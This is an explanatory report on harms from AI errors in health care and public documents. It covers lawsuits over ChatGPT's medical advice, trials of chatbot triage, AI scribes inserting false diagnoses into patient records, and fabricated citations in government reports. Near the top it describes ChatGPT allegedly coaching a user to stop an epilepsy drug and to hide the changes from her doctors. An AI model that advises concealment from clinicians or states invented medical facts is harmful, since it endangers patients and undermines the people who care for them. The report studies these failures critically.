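Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, died of a seizure in February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI and Altman in a California state court on 27 October, alleging that ChatGPT helped her cut her daily dose of lamotrigine, an epilepsy drug, from 400 milligrams to zero. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports the claim that ChatGPT designed the schedule for reducing the dose. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died* reports that ChatGPT also allegedly advised her to hide medication changes from her doctors.

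One alleged exchange comes closer to a hallucination than anything reported in the Winters case. Wan asked ChatGPT whether she could cut up her pills without telling her doctor. It replied that she "absolutely" could, according to New York Times reporting recounted in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026). It called this a very common method of "self-initiated dosage adjustment" that some doctors tolerate. Several medical professionals told the newspaper they had never heard the term.

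If no such recognised method exists, ChatGPT invented it. But Dupré describes the exchange alongside Wan's attempts to reduce an antidepressant, so it may not have concerned the epilepsy drug. It could still have made her more willing to change other doses on her own. The tapering schedule would be bad advice, and ChatGPT allegedly suggested hiding changes from doctors, the people most likely to stop her.

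Causation is hard to settle here as well. Wan's medication had become less effective around 2021, and she was having seizures almost daily while still taking it. Stopping an epilepsy drug can cause dangerous seizures, but a court would have to consider whether she might have died anyway. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested the allegation.

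By 2025 Wan was exchanging more than 1,500 messages a week with ChatGPT, so there should be plenty of chat records. The full logs could show how often ChatGPT also told her to speak to a doctor and what she asked just before its worst replies, which a few quoted lines can't. That would make this case easier to judge than the bromide poisoning.

A third lawsuit, filed in May 2026, concerns a man who died of an accidental overdose in 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT coached him to take a dangerous combination of substances. One of the family's lawyers said in a press release from the Tech Justice Law Project that the man "believed he was receiving accurate medical guidance". OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it was still working to improve ChatGPT's safety. If ChatGPT described the combination as safe, that false statement could have led directly to his death, but this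 allegation is also unproven.

### A trial with members of the public

Individual cases can't show whether people who consult chatbots make better or worse decisions on average. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this question, led from Oxford, with 1,298 adults in the UK. Participants read a description of symptoms and imagined they were the patient. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered.

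Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers gave each of three groups a chatbot running a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and let a control group use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 answers.

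People with a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of care, which matters more for safety. Across all four groups, only about 43% of these choices were right, and people tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was whether or not they had a chatbot.

The models did far better when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly:

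| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right care, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message left out details the model needed, and only seven of those participants supplied more later. When a model did name a relevant condition, participants left it out of their final answer about half the time. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were correct, so participants had to work out which suggestion was right.

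Some replies were dangerous in themselves. When two participants described almost the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one reply recommended emergency care and the other recommended lying down in a dark room. In another conversation, the model gave part of an American phone number and then Australia's emergency number. The trial measured the overall effect of using a chatbot, so it can't show how much of the damage came from false statements and how much from poor communication.

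The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. Newer models would probably do better on the scenarios alone, but Bean and colleagues doubt that this would necessarily carry over to conversations with real people. When they had a language model play the patient instead, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, so a test with simulated patients would have made the chatbots look much more helpful than they were. Nobody in the trial was really ill, though, and a frightened patient might describe symptoms more fully or leave out more.

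### How ChatGPT Health handled emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, put 30 invented medical scenarios to it, each with and without findings such as blood tests. They varied details such as the patient's race and sex, and whether family or friends played down the symptoms, which produced 960 replies. Half came from cases with a single correct level of urgency:

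| Correct advice | Replies | Correct | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | All too cautious |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | Few |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | About a quarter |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48.4% | All not urgent enough |

The failure in 33 of the 64 emergency replies (52%) drew the most attention. Haxton (2026), in *ChatGPT Health putting lives at risk*, wrongly reported it as inaccurate advice in more than half of all the cases assessed. The advice was right in about 66% of the clear cases.

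Those 64 replies came from only two medical situations. ChatGPT Health underestimated a severe asthma attack in 28 of 32 replies, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in five of 32. In an additional test, it made no such error in 128 replies about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. The error rate across all six emergencies was 17%. Neither 17% nor 52% is an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, because adding a different condition could change the rate greatly.

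The asthma errors were mainly errors of judgement. One reply correctly described raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, but then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. The test format may have made matters worse, because Ramaswamy and colleagues required a single choice from four levels of urgency. An ordinary reply might have recommended seeing a doctor the next day and going to hospital if the breathing got worse. The advice about hospital could save a patient's life, but only if the patient noticed the change in time.

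Missing warnings were a separate problem. One scenario described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 replies when the prompt contained only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal test results. Only four of the 14 versions of suicidal scenarios triggered the banner.

Reassurance from family or friends also affected the advice. In borderline cases, it raised the share of replies with a changed urgency recommendation from 3.3% to 13.3%. Of the 32 changed replies, 30 were still within the range the doctors considered acceptable, so this was a smaller danger than the missed asthma attacks.

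### Harmful advice and missing advice

A chatbot can harm a patient by recommending the wrong treatment or by failing to mention the right one. NOHARM, a test of medical advice, measures these errors separately. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) bases the test's 100 core cases on real written questions from primary-care doctors to specialists at Stanford. The latest version, from 2026, adds ten variants of each case, for a total of 1,100 tasks.

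Specialists and other doctors rated 4,249 possible actions from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher counts as a harmful omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower counts as harmful advice. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors who rated the action agreed that it was. In one case, a cancer patient had suffered a serious reaction to an infusion of nivolumab. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended going ahead with the dose cautiously, with other drugs to reduce the reaction. Such advice can be harmful even if it contains no invented facts.

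The share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across 20 language models and four medical tools that search for sources before answering. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Hallucinations can therefore directly account for only some of the rest, although a false statement about a patient could lead a model to leave out a treatment.

Wu and colleagues warn that these percentages are not rates of injury in real care. The grading software often marked an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. The figures are also calculated as if someone would follow the answer as a complete plan, but the questions came from doctors, who usually know what to add. A patient at home is less likely to notice that a test or a warning is missing.

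*IatroBench* (2026) found the same imbalance in a test of six models, with the analysis planned in advance. Average scores for harm from omission ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while no model scored above 0.61 for harm from bad advice. GPT-5.2 had one of the widest gaps, with 1.13 for omission and 0.09 for bad advice. Claude Opus scored the answers and was also one of the models tested, so the ranking of models is less reliable than the overall pattern.

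*No-Harm-Jury* (2026) summarises a smaller study in which Draelos and colleagues put 222 questions from patients to Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama 3 and judged between 5% and 13% of the answers unsafe. An unsafe answer may contain a false statement, make a bad recommendation or leave out information, so these rates are not hallucination rates either.

### False health statements in Google's AI Overviews

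Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above ordinary search results, can also give health advice to people who haven't opened a chatbot. In January 2026, the Guardian reported that one had advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Specialists said this was the opposite of the right advice, because patients who can't keep their weight up may become too weak for treatment. Another summary listed the Pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer.

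Both statements were false, but they count as hallucinations only if the pages Google drew on did not contain them. A third example was closer to an omission. A summary gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without saying that they vary with factors such as age and sex, so someone with liver disease could have wrongly concluded that a result was normal.

Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots, and that the summaries linked to reputable sources and recommended seeking expert advice. It later removed the summaries for some searches about liver tests. None of the Guardian's examples included a patient harmed by following a summary, so they are cases of exposure rather than injury. The summaries could still reach many people because they appear whether or not the person searching wanted an AI answer. Julie Ayre, a health-literacy researcher in Sydney, told Haxton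 that the summaries are now "hard to ignore".

### Benefits, and the missing injury rate

Many people who ask a chatbot have no doctor available at that moment, so the harm from wrong answers has to be compared with the harm from doing nothing. Wu and colleagues scored doing nothing as a hypothetical response and found that it had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any model they tested. This comparison somewhat favours the chatbots, because the realistic alternative is often a search engine or a wait for an appointment.

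Chatbots can also match an official service on clear emergencies. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the online symptom checker of NHS 111, Britain's urgent-care advice service. Both chatbots recommended hospital for all five written emergency cases, including a pulmonary embolism. For one of them, a sudden form of glaucoma, the NHS checker recommended a call with a nurse instead. Both chatbots overestimated the urgency of a kidney infection, which the NHS checker classified correctly. Five emergency cases are far too few to establish which is safer.

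Some of the benefit comes before or after an appointment. Shaddy Hanna, a general practitioner in Sydney, told Haxton that patients who have used ChatGPT often arrive better informed and with more specific questions, though he worries about how confidently it can give wrong answers. There is still little evidence from real care. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that a Kenyan trial of a tool for clinicians found no sign of danger among 9,691 patients and no significant benefit.

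None of this evidence shows how often false chatbot answers injure patients. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, according to ARY News. If one in ten million of them were seriously injured as a result, there would be four serious injuries a day, or about 1,460 a year. The known cases are compatible with that number, but also with a much smaller one, because nobody knows what share of injuries leads to a lawsuit or a case report.

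Most injuries of this kind would be hard to recognise. The man with bromide poisoning did not at first report taking anything unusual, and his doctors learned about ChatGPT only after his mind had cleared. A doctor who treats a late-diagnosed illness may never ask where the patient looked for advice. Counting injuries would require matching conversations held by AI companies with medical records held by hospitals.

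Even a complete count of injuries would not show whether chatbots do more harm than good. Some of the injured would have made the same decision after an ordinary search or a talk with a friend. Other people avoid injury because a chatbot's answer prompts them to go to hospital in time, and they have no reason to sue or to appear in a case report. To measure the overall effect, researchers would have to follow the health of people who use chatbots and of similar people who don't, preferably by assigning access at random.

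## What happens when invented facts enter medical records and clinicians' tools?

A false entry in a medical record can mislead every doctor, nurse and pharmacist who reads it later, whereas a wrong chatbot answer usually reaches one person. In tests, AI scribes, which draft notes from recorded consultations, often produce false entries. Some have reached real records, and a similar tool's false summary led to a patient being invited to screening for a disease they did not have. Clinicians may also copy mistakes into their notes from clinical decision support, which is software that advises them on diagnosis or treatment during care. In a Kenyan study of one such tool, about one response in 13 contained harmful advice, but safety concerns were much more common in the clinicians' own notes.

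About 30% of US doctors use an AI scribe, according to Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* (2026). Several trials have found that these scribes ease the burden of paperwork, which takes doctors roughly 2.3 hours for every eight hours of patient care.

### How speech becomes a note

A scribe turns the recorded conversation into a transcript. A language model then turns the transcript into a structured note, typically with the patient's history, any examination findings, a diagnosis and a plan. The clinician should read the draft, correct it and sign it. *For the record*, a review of the technology, explains that transcription only has to match what people said, while writing the note also requires judgement about what matters and what to leave out.

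Some transcription errors are absurd enough to catch at a glance. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch-language cardiology clinic where the stomach drug pantoprazole was transcribed as *plantenzorg*, or "plant care". Other errors are plausible. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial scribes and found that one had changed Cetraben, a skin cream, to cetirizine, an allergy tablet.

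Speech recognition can also invent whole sentences. Koenecke and colleagues reported in *Careless Whisper* (2024) that about 1% of the transcripts they made with OpenAI's Whisper contained phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Long pauses made this more likely. Some AI medical scribes used Whisper, but the study is weak evidence about scribes in 2026 because its recordings were not medical consultations and the researchers made most of the transcripts in 2023.

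The language model can introduce errors even when the transcript is correct. Two of the three scribes in Fox and colleagues' test wrote examination findings into notes of telephone consultations, where no examination was possible. In one of these calls the clinician said they could not examine the patient, yet the note included an examination section describing the rash. Another patient's name was inaudible on the recording, and the note gave it as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy.

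Errors in a note's treatment plan are especially risky because other staff may carry them out. One AI scribe listed a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions. When a patient at a cardiology appointment described a history of cancer, the draft note included the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy".

### The Ontario audit

Ontario's government tested scribes before approving them for doctors to buy, and the results became public in the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations. Medical professionals then compared the scribes' notes with the recordings. All 20 of the products that won approval had made errors:

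| Error | Products, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Invented information | 9 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 |
| Missed key mental-health details in at least one test | 17 |
| Missed some or all of the mental-health details in both tests | 6 |

The invented details included referrals for therapy and blood tests that nobody in the recordings had mentioned. Some notes included "no masses found" when no examination had taken place, which could falsely reassure a later doctor. The auditor counts wrong drugs separately from hallucinations, but a note that names a drug the doctor did not prescribe also presents a falsehood as fact. The missing mental-health details are omissions rather than false statements.

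These figures count products rather than individual notes. If each product wrote one note per recording, there were 40 notes, and between nine and 18 of them contained invented information. Two recordings are too few to estimate how often any one product makes errors. The test may also have made the products look more accurate than they are, because vendors produced the notes on their own premises. They signed a statement that the notes were unedited, but could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result.

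Accuracy had little influence on which products won approval. It was worth 20 of the 530 points in the scoring, or 4%, while a vendor's presence in Ontario was worth 159, or 30%. Vendors needed 371 points overall, but there was no minimum score for accuracy. Approved vendors averaged 405 points, including 12 for accuracy, so a vendor with otherwise average scores could have scored zero for accuracy and still passed by 22 points.

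Supply Ontario rejected the auditor's recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, arguing that the scoring and the mandatory requirements together were enough. But vendors only had to declare that they met the mandatory requirements, including one on producing comprehensive notes, and a declaration is weaker evidence than a test. The agency did agree to set minimum scores in future.

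Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible, replied that the errors arose during officials' review of the scribes and "not actually in operational use with doctors", according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. The broadcaster CHCH reported that Shelley Spence, the auditor general, answered that the technology "is in use", including at an appointment of her own. Both statements are accurate. The audit contains no real patient's note, so it shows that harm is plausible, not that patients were exposed to it. But doctors were then free to buy the same products that had made the errors.

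Will Falk, a health consultant quoted in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), objected that the audit covered scribes from 2024 and did not examine current use. He also said that clinicians are expected to review the notes in every serious deployment. Ontario's doctors had guidelines for this review, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had done it.

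### Error rates in practice

Studies of AI scribes in real clinics mostly rely on doctors to judge their own notes. In the pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024 and rated 356 of them. Fox and colleagues reported that the most common problem was accidental omission, which affected 18% of the rated notes. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study of one American medical group, also relied on doctors' reports on their own notes and found that hallucinations and omissions were infrequent. Both studies probably undercount errors, because doctors can report only the ones they notice.

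In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, an August 2025 survey of UK general practitioners, 45 of the 141 respondents who used an AI scribe saw errors often or always, and 20 of those 45 reported errors with significant to critical implications. Yet 78 of the 141 rated the notes as better than standard ones, and 112 said they spent less time on documentation. Most used the same product, Heidi Health, so the survey provides little evidence about other products.

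Fox and colleagues ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through their three AI scribes. Language models flagged possible errors in the resulting 565 notes. Each flagged error then went through two more model reviews aimed at refuting it, and a third model settled disagreements. By this method, 31.3% of notes contained at least one error. The scribes had no access to a patient record, which would normally supply a name and sex. Excluding invented identities and dates reduced the figure to 24.8%.

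The results depended heavily on how strict the review was. When the researchers rechecked a fifth of the notes with a more lenient standard of proof, the share of suspected errors counted as real rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard and the reviewing model, between 28% and 97% of these notes were found to contain an error. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 sampled errors, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in another sample. However, the two also judged that all 13 of the rejected cases they saw were real errors. Either the strict standard discards many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree with whatever a checker flags.

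Some published hallucination rates are far lower, at around 1–3% according to *Beyond human ears*, partly because they use a different unit. In research by Asgari and colleagues that Fox and colleagues cite, 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences of notes written by language models and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. If a note has 20 sentences and errors fall at random, the chance that it contains at least one hallucination is

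1 − (1 − 0.0147)^20 ≈ 26%

Errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, which would lower the share of notes affected. Even so, a rate of 1.47% per sentence could mean that a large minority of notes contain errors. Buyers comparing products need to know whether an error rate refers to sentences or notes, and how strict the reviewers were.

### False entries in real patients' records

The clearest case of an invented entry affecting care involves Annie, a tool made by Anima Health that summarised incoming documents for a London general practice. In 2025 a healthy man in his twenties was invited to diabetic eye screening, though he had never had diabetes. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reviewed his records and found an entry labelled as Annie's work, dating from around the time he had gone to hospital with tonsillitis. The entry described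 chest pain, probable heart disease and type 2 diabetes instead of tonsillitis, and listed drugs and doses. It gave the document's source as "Health Hospital", at 456 Care Road, Health City.

A nurse questioned the diagnosis at a routine blood test the day after he opened the letter. Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the National Health Service (NHS), called the incident "a one-off case of human error". A member of staff had spotted the mistake and started to correct the summary, but was distracted and accidentally saved the original version. This human error let a false diagnosis produced by the software get past the check.

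This is a documented harm, though a small one. The false output added the diabetes diagnosis to an identifiable patient's record and apparently triggered the invitation. Nolan infers the link to the invitation, but the record contained no genuine diagnosis that could explain it. The patient had some worry and the trouble of getting his record examined. A false entry about drugs or heart disease could have done more damage in an emergency, when he might have been unable to correct it.

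In Australia, a patient named Ms Green read the letter her specialist had sent to her GP after kidney stone surgery in March 2026. The letter said she was microdosing mushrooms and suggested that this might explain earlier bleeding around her kidneys, according to ABC News' *Error by AI scribe during medical appointment leaves patient devastated* (2026). *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) reported that she had never taken psychedelic mushrooms. A false explanation for bleeding could discourage a doctor from looking for the real cause. Ms Green found the error before it had any reported effect on her treatment, but the discovery distressed her.

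Patients in England have found similar errors. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a test result of "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage. The scribe dropped "null", leaving the patient with a diagnosis associated with multiple sclerosis. Another scribe wrote that a doctor had advised a patient to keep taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. The article attributes the errors to inaccurate transcription rather than hallucination, but inaccurate transcription can't explain advice about a drug that never came up.

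Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, collected 44 accounts from the public. In one, published in *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), a patient who worked in healthcare noticed a misdiagnosis in a summary of their appointment. Staff eventually corrected it, but told the patient it was a typo. People chose whether to send in their stories, so the accounts are evidence that such errors happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

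Researchers have published little about injuries from clinicians' AI tools. *The Risks to Patients Associated with Using Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Zhang, Le and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 272 publications on AI in pharmacy that mentioned a risk to patients. Of these, 181 discussed the risk in two sentences or less. Most of those that mentioned hallucination did so in passing, without examining what harm might follow.

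### Comparison with notes written by people

Medical records contained many errors before AI scribes arrived. In a survey of 1,800 adults in England, almost one in four had found a mistake in their records (Campbell, 2025, *Quarter of patients 'have found errors in their medical records'*). Some records listed illnesses the patients had never had, and some mistakes had led to missed tests, refused care or unnecessary medication. The survey counted people who had ever found a mistake anywhere in their records, so its result can't be compared with an error rate for single notes.

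Fox and colleagues describe a fairer comparison by Palm and colleagues (2025), which used AI and physician notes from the same consultations. Hallucinations appeared in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. By this measure, the scribe added 11 percentage points to the 20% expected without it. The scribe's maker ran the comparison, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the difference. But its reviewers recorded only whether a note contained a hallucination, not how serious it was.

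In another experiment where people did better, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave five standard cases to 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers. Thirty raters, who did not know which notes were which, scored the AI notes lower on every measure of quality. People may take more care in an experiment than at the end of a long clinic, which would make the human notes look better than usual. The rating scale is also unreliable. When two people used it to rate the same emergency-department notes in an earlier study, their scores had a correlation of only 0.07. *For the record* cites other studies in which AI notes scored well for organisation and thoroughness.

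Whether doctors or AI scribes make more errors overall, a fault in a scribe product can affect patients at every practice that uses it, while a doctor's repeated error would affect only that doctor's own patients. In 22 consultations in Fox and colleagues' test, one product left out a diagnosis that the clinician had stated aloud. The other two products made no errors of this kind.

### Decision support in Kenyan clinics

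*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined clinicians' errors and a model's errors in the same records, from 16 clinics in and around Nairobi run by Penda Health, a private network. Most of the clinicians were clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians. After entering their notes, clinicians could press a button to send them, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returned possible diagnoses, gaps in the examination and advice on treatment, which the clinician could ignore.

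Clinicians used the tool in 47% of consultations between July and September 2024. A panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 of these, comparing the clinician's first notes, the model's response and the final notes:

| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety concern in the clinician's first notes | 547 | 37% |
| Potential harm from those notes severe or life-threatening | 137 | 9% |
| Hallucination in the model's response | 50 | 3.4% |
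| Harmful recommendation in the model's response | 115 | 7.8% |
| Harmful recommendation reflected in the final notes | 67 | 4.6% |
| Risk in the first notes fully removed with the tool | 67 | 4.6% |
| Risk in the first notes partly removed with the tool | 51 | 3.5% |

Many of the hallucinations were misread abbreviations or drug names. In one, the model expanded "FGC", which the clinician had used for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". In another, it reported that a patient showed no signs of dehydration when the notes did not mention dehydration. The panel also counted clinical misjudgements as hallucinations, such as treating an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal in Nairobi, where it is normal because of the altitude. A narrower definition would give a rate below 3.4%.

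Hallucinations can account for fewer than half of the 115 responses with harmful recommendations, because only 50 responses contained a hallucination. The most common faults were unsuitable medication, in 54 responses, and failure to mention an important possible diagnosis, in 37. The panel rated 78 of the 115 as minor concerns and 37 as major. One reviewer gave ten of the major ratings, and a later check found that many of them were judgement calls.

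The clinicians' own notes had similar faults. Of the 547 notes with a safety concern, 272 involved unsuitable medication, 230 left out an important possible diagnosis and 120 gave a wrong diagnosis. The tool sometimes helped. A clinician had diagnosed a 25-year-old woman with only a runny nose, then added signs of anaemia to the record after the model pointed them out in her blood test. For a child with cough and abdominal pain, the model suggested possible constipation, which led to an examination and a full treatment plan.

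Altogether, the tool helped remove or reduce a risk in 118 records, while harmful advice appeared in the final notes of 67. The abstract describes all 118 risks as fully removed, but the results section lists 67 as fully removed and 51 as partly removed. The totals suggest more benefit than harm, although one dangerous prescription could outweigh several small improvements. The benefit could also have been much larger, because in 362 records, a quarter of the total, clinicians continued with a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the model.

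Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians followed 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. The gap may not mean that bad advice was more persuasive, because the later check found that most of the cases rated as major involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that was already in the clinician's first notes. That test or treatment would appear in the final notes even if the clinician had never read the advice. Clinicians also reported losing confidence in the tool when its advice didn't suit local conditions, which may have led them to ignore good advice.

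Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed by the 115 harmful recommendations. But only 67 patients had final notes that reflected the advice, and in a group that small, the true injury rate could still be as high as about 4%. The study also had no comparison group treated without the tool, so it can't show whether patients did better or worse overall. The Kenyan trial of a clinicians' tool described earlier did make that comparison, and found no sign of danger and no significant benefit.

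Penda Health used GPT-4o, now an old model, without adding Kenyan treatment guidelines. A newer model with those guidelines might make fewer errors, but that would not have helped in the 362 cases where clinicians kept to a risky plan despite good advice.

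## How did invented evidence get into government reports?

In 2025 and 2026, journalists and academics found citations to non-existent sources in at least five major documents that governments had written or paid for, all of them already public. In the best-documented case, consultants introduced the false citations after finishing their analysis, while using AI to tidy the footnotes.

### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

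On 22 May 2025, a commission led by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., released a 73-page report on chronic disease in children, known as the MAHA report. The commission included cabinet officials and senior government scientists. A week later, the news outlet NOTUS reported in *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist* that seven of the report's sources did not appear to exist. One was a study of anxiety in adolescents credited to the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, who told NOTUS she had not written it.

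The commission had also misread real studies. It cited one review as evidence that therapy works as well as psychiatric drugs, but the review only compared antidepressants with one another and with a placebo. Tuquero (2025), of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, counts four non-existent papers and three mischaracterised ones. Those totals match the examples NOTUS described individually, so the count may not be independent.

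The Washington Post's *White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI* reported that some web addresses in the MAHA report's footnotes contained "oaicite", a marker that OpenAI's tools leave. At least 37 of the 522 footnotes appeared more than once. The White House referred questions about AI to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which did not answer them. The marker is strong evidence that somebody collected some of the references with an OpenAI tool. It is weaker evidence that the seven missing sources came from one, because the only marker whose position the Post described was attached to a newspaper article on baby formula.

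Within hours of the first story, the White House had replaced all seven nonexistent citations. According to NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Has Been Updated to Replace Citations That Didn’t Exist*, it replaced five with completely different references and two with real studies by the same named authors. Officials changed at least 18 citations in all, and some of the new ones were wrong too. They replaced the misread review with an overview by the psychologist Pim Cuijpers, who told NOTUS that his research covered only adults. Officials had marked corrections in the document earlier that week, but stopped as reporters found more errors.

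Lynch, a Democratic member of Congress, demanded all the drafts, an account of how HHS had used AI, and each person's role in the drafting (Lynch, 2025). Those records could show where the false references came from. HHS faced a similar problem in 2026, when a federal judge found that it had based its teen pregnancy policy on non-existent citations, according to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026).

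### Two reports in Newfoundland and Labrador

In August 2025, the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador published its Education Accord, a ten-year plan for schools and universities. Two professors at Memorial University, Karen Goodnough and Anne Burke, led the work, which cost about C$755,000. The following month, Radio-Canada revealed that the plan cited sources that did not exist. Price (2025), in *Canada*, quotes a CBC report of at least 15 such sources, including a supposed 2008 film called *Schoolyard Games*.

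The education department later described the false citations as "generated by AI", but did not explain who had used AI. The professors told the CBC that they did not know where the errors arose and could "only assume that it happened with government". *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government*, an article in the local news outlet The Independent (not the British newspaper), reports both accounts. The government removed the plan from its website and hired an editing firm to check every reference.

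The Independent itself found the errors in the second report, a 526-page plan for staffing the province's health service. The consulting firm Deloitte wrote it for nearly C$1.6 million, and the government published it in May 2025. At least four of its citations were false, according to The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I*. One credited Martha MacLeod, a retired nursing professor, and her colleagues with a study of whether a programme to retain rural nurses was worth its cost. MacLeod said her team had never done such an analysis and had never had the financial data for one.

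In The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*, a Deloitte spokesperson confirmed that AI was "selectively used to support a small number of research citations" but said it had not written the report. The Independent's *Provincial government responds to Deloitte report found to contain false citations* reports that Deloitte accepted that all four citations were wrong and that the government ordered it to review the rest. The firm promised corrections but did not answer questions about a refund.

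### Deloitte's report on Australian welfare penalties

A month before the Canadian discovery, Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee for a report in Australia. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had hired the firm in December 2024 to examine the Targeted Compliance Framework, an IT system that automates penalties for jobseekers. The contract was worth A$440,000, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*.

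Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that Deloitte's report cited a book he had never heard of, supposedly by his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford. He told the Associated Press that the book was either an AI hallucination or "the world's best kept secret". *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025; price in US dollars) describes how he alerted the press.

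The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released letters and emails that include a journalist's list of the errors. The report cited one non-existent book by Crawford on five pages and another on a sixth. It also cited an article by Carolyn Adams that did not appear to exist, and gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney. The most serious error was an invented quotation from a federal judge in a welfare case brought by Deanna Amato. The case itself was a real Federal Court proceeding, although Storyboard18 called it fabricated.

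Deloitte explained the cause in a letter of 2 September 2025, which the Department of Finance later released. After completing the review, the team used ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house tool running OpenAI models, for two publishing tasks. The team entered a prepared summary of the Amato case and asked for a shorter one, which is probably how the false quotation arose. It also entered its source list and draft footnotes and asked the tool to complete the citations in the required style. Staff checked the results and corrected some errors but missed others.

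The employment department had agreed to the use of a different ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the system's computer code. Deloitte said in its letter that the department knew the cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary there, replied that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed references but had never told the department that AI was responsible.

When Deloitte revised the report, it added a disclosure about the agreed code-analysis tool. Its list of changes mentions no disclosure about the tools it had blamed for the errors. Press coverage presented the added disclosure as an admission that AI had helped produce the report, so readers could easily have blamed the wrong tool for the false references.

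Rishniw asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, and it agreed. In October, Deloitte's Australian chief executive apologised in a letter to the department (Deloitte, 2025), admitting that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The September letter had described the AI output as reviewed in line with company policy.

### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa's Cabinet approved the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' draft national AI policy, and the government published it for comment on 10 April 2026 (Nozulela, 2026). The news outlet News24 then found fictitious academic sources in the reference list. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says they made up 10% or more of the academic references, while ITWeb (2026) reports that there were as many as six.

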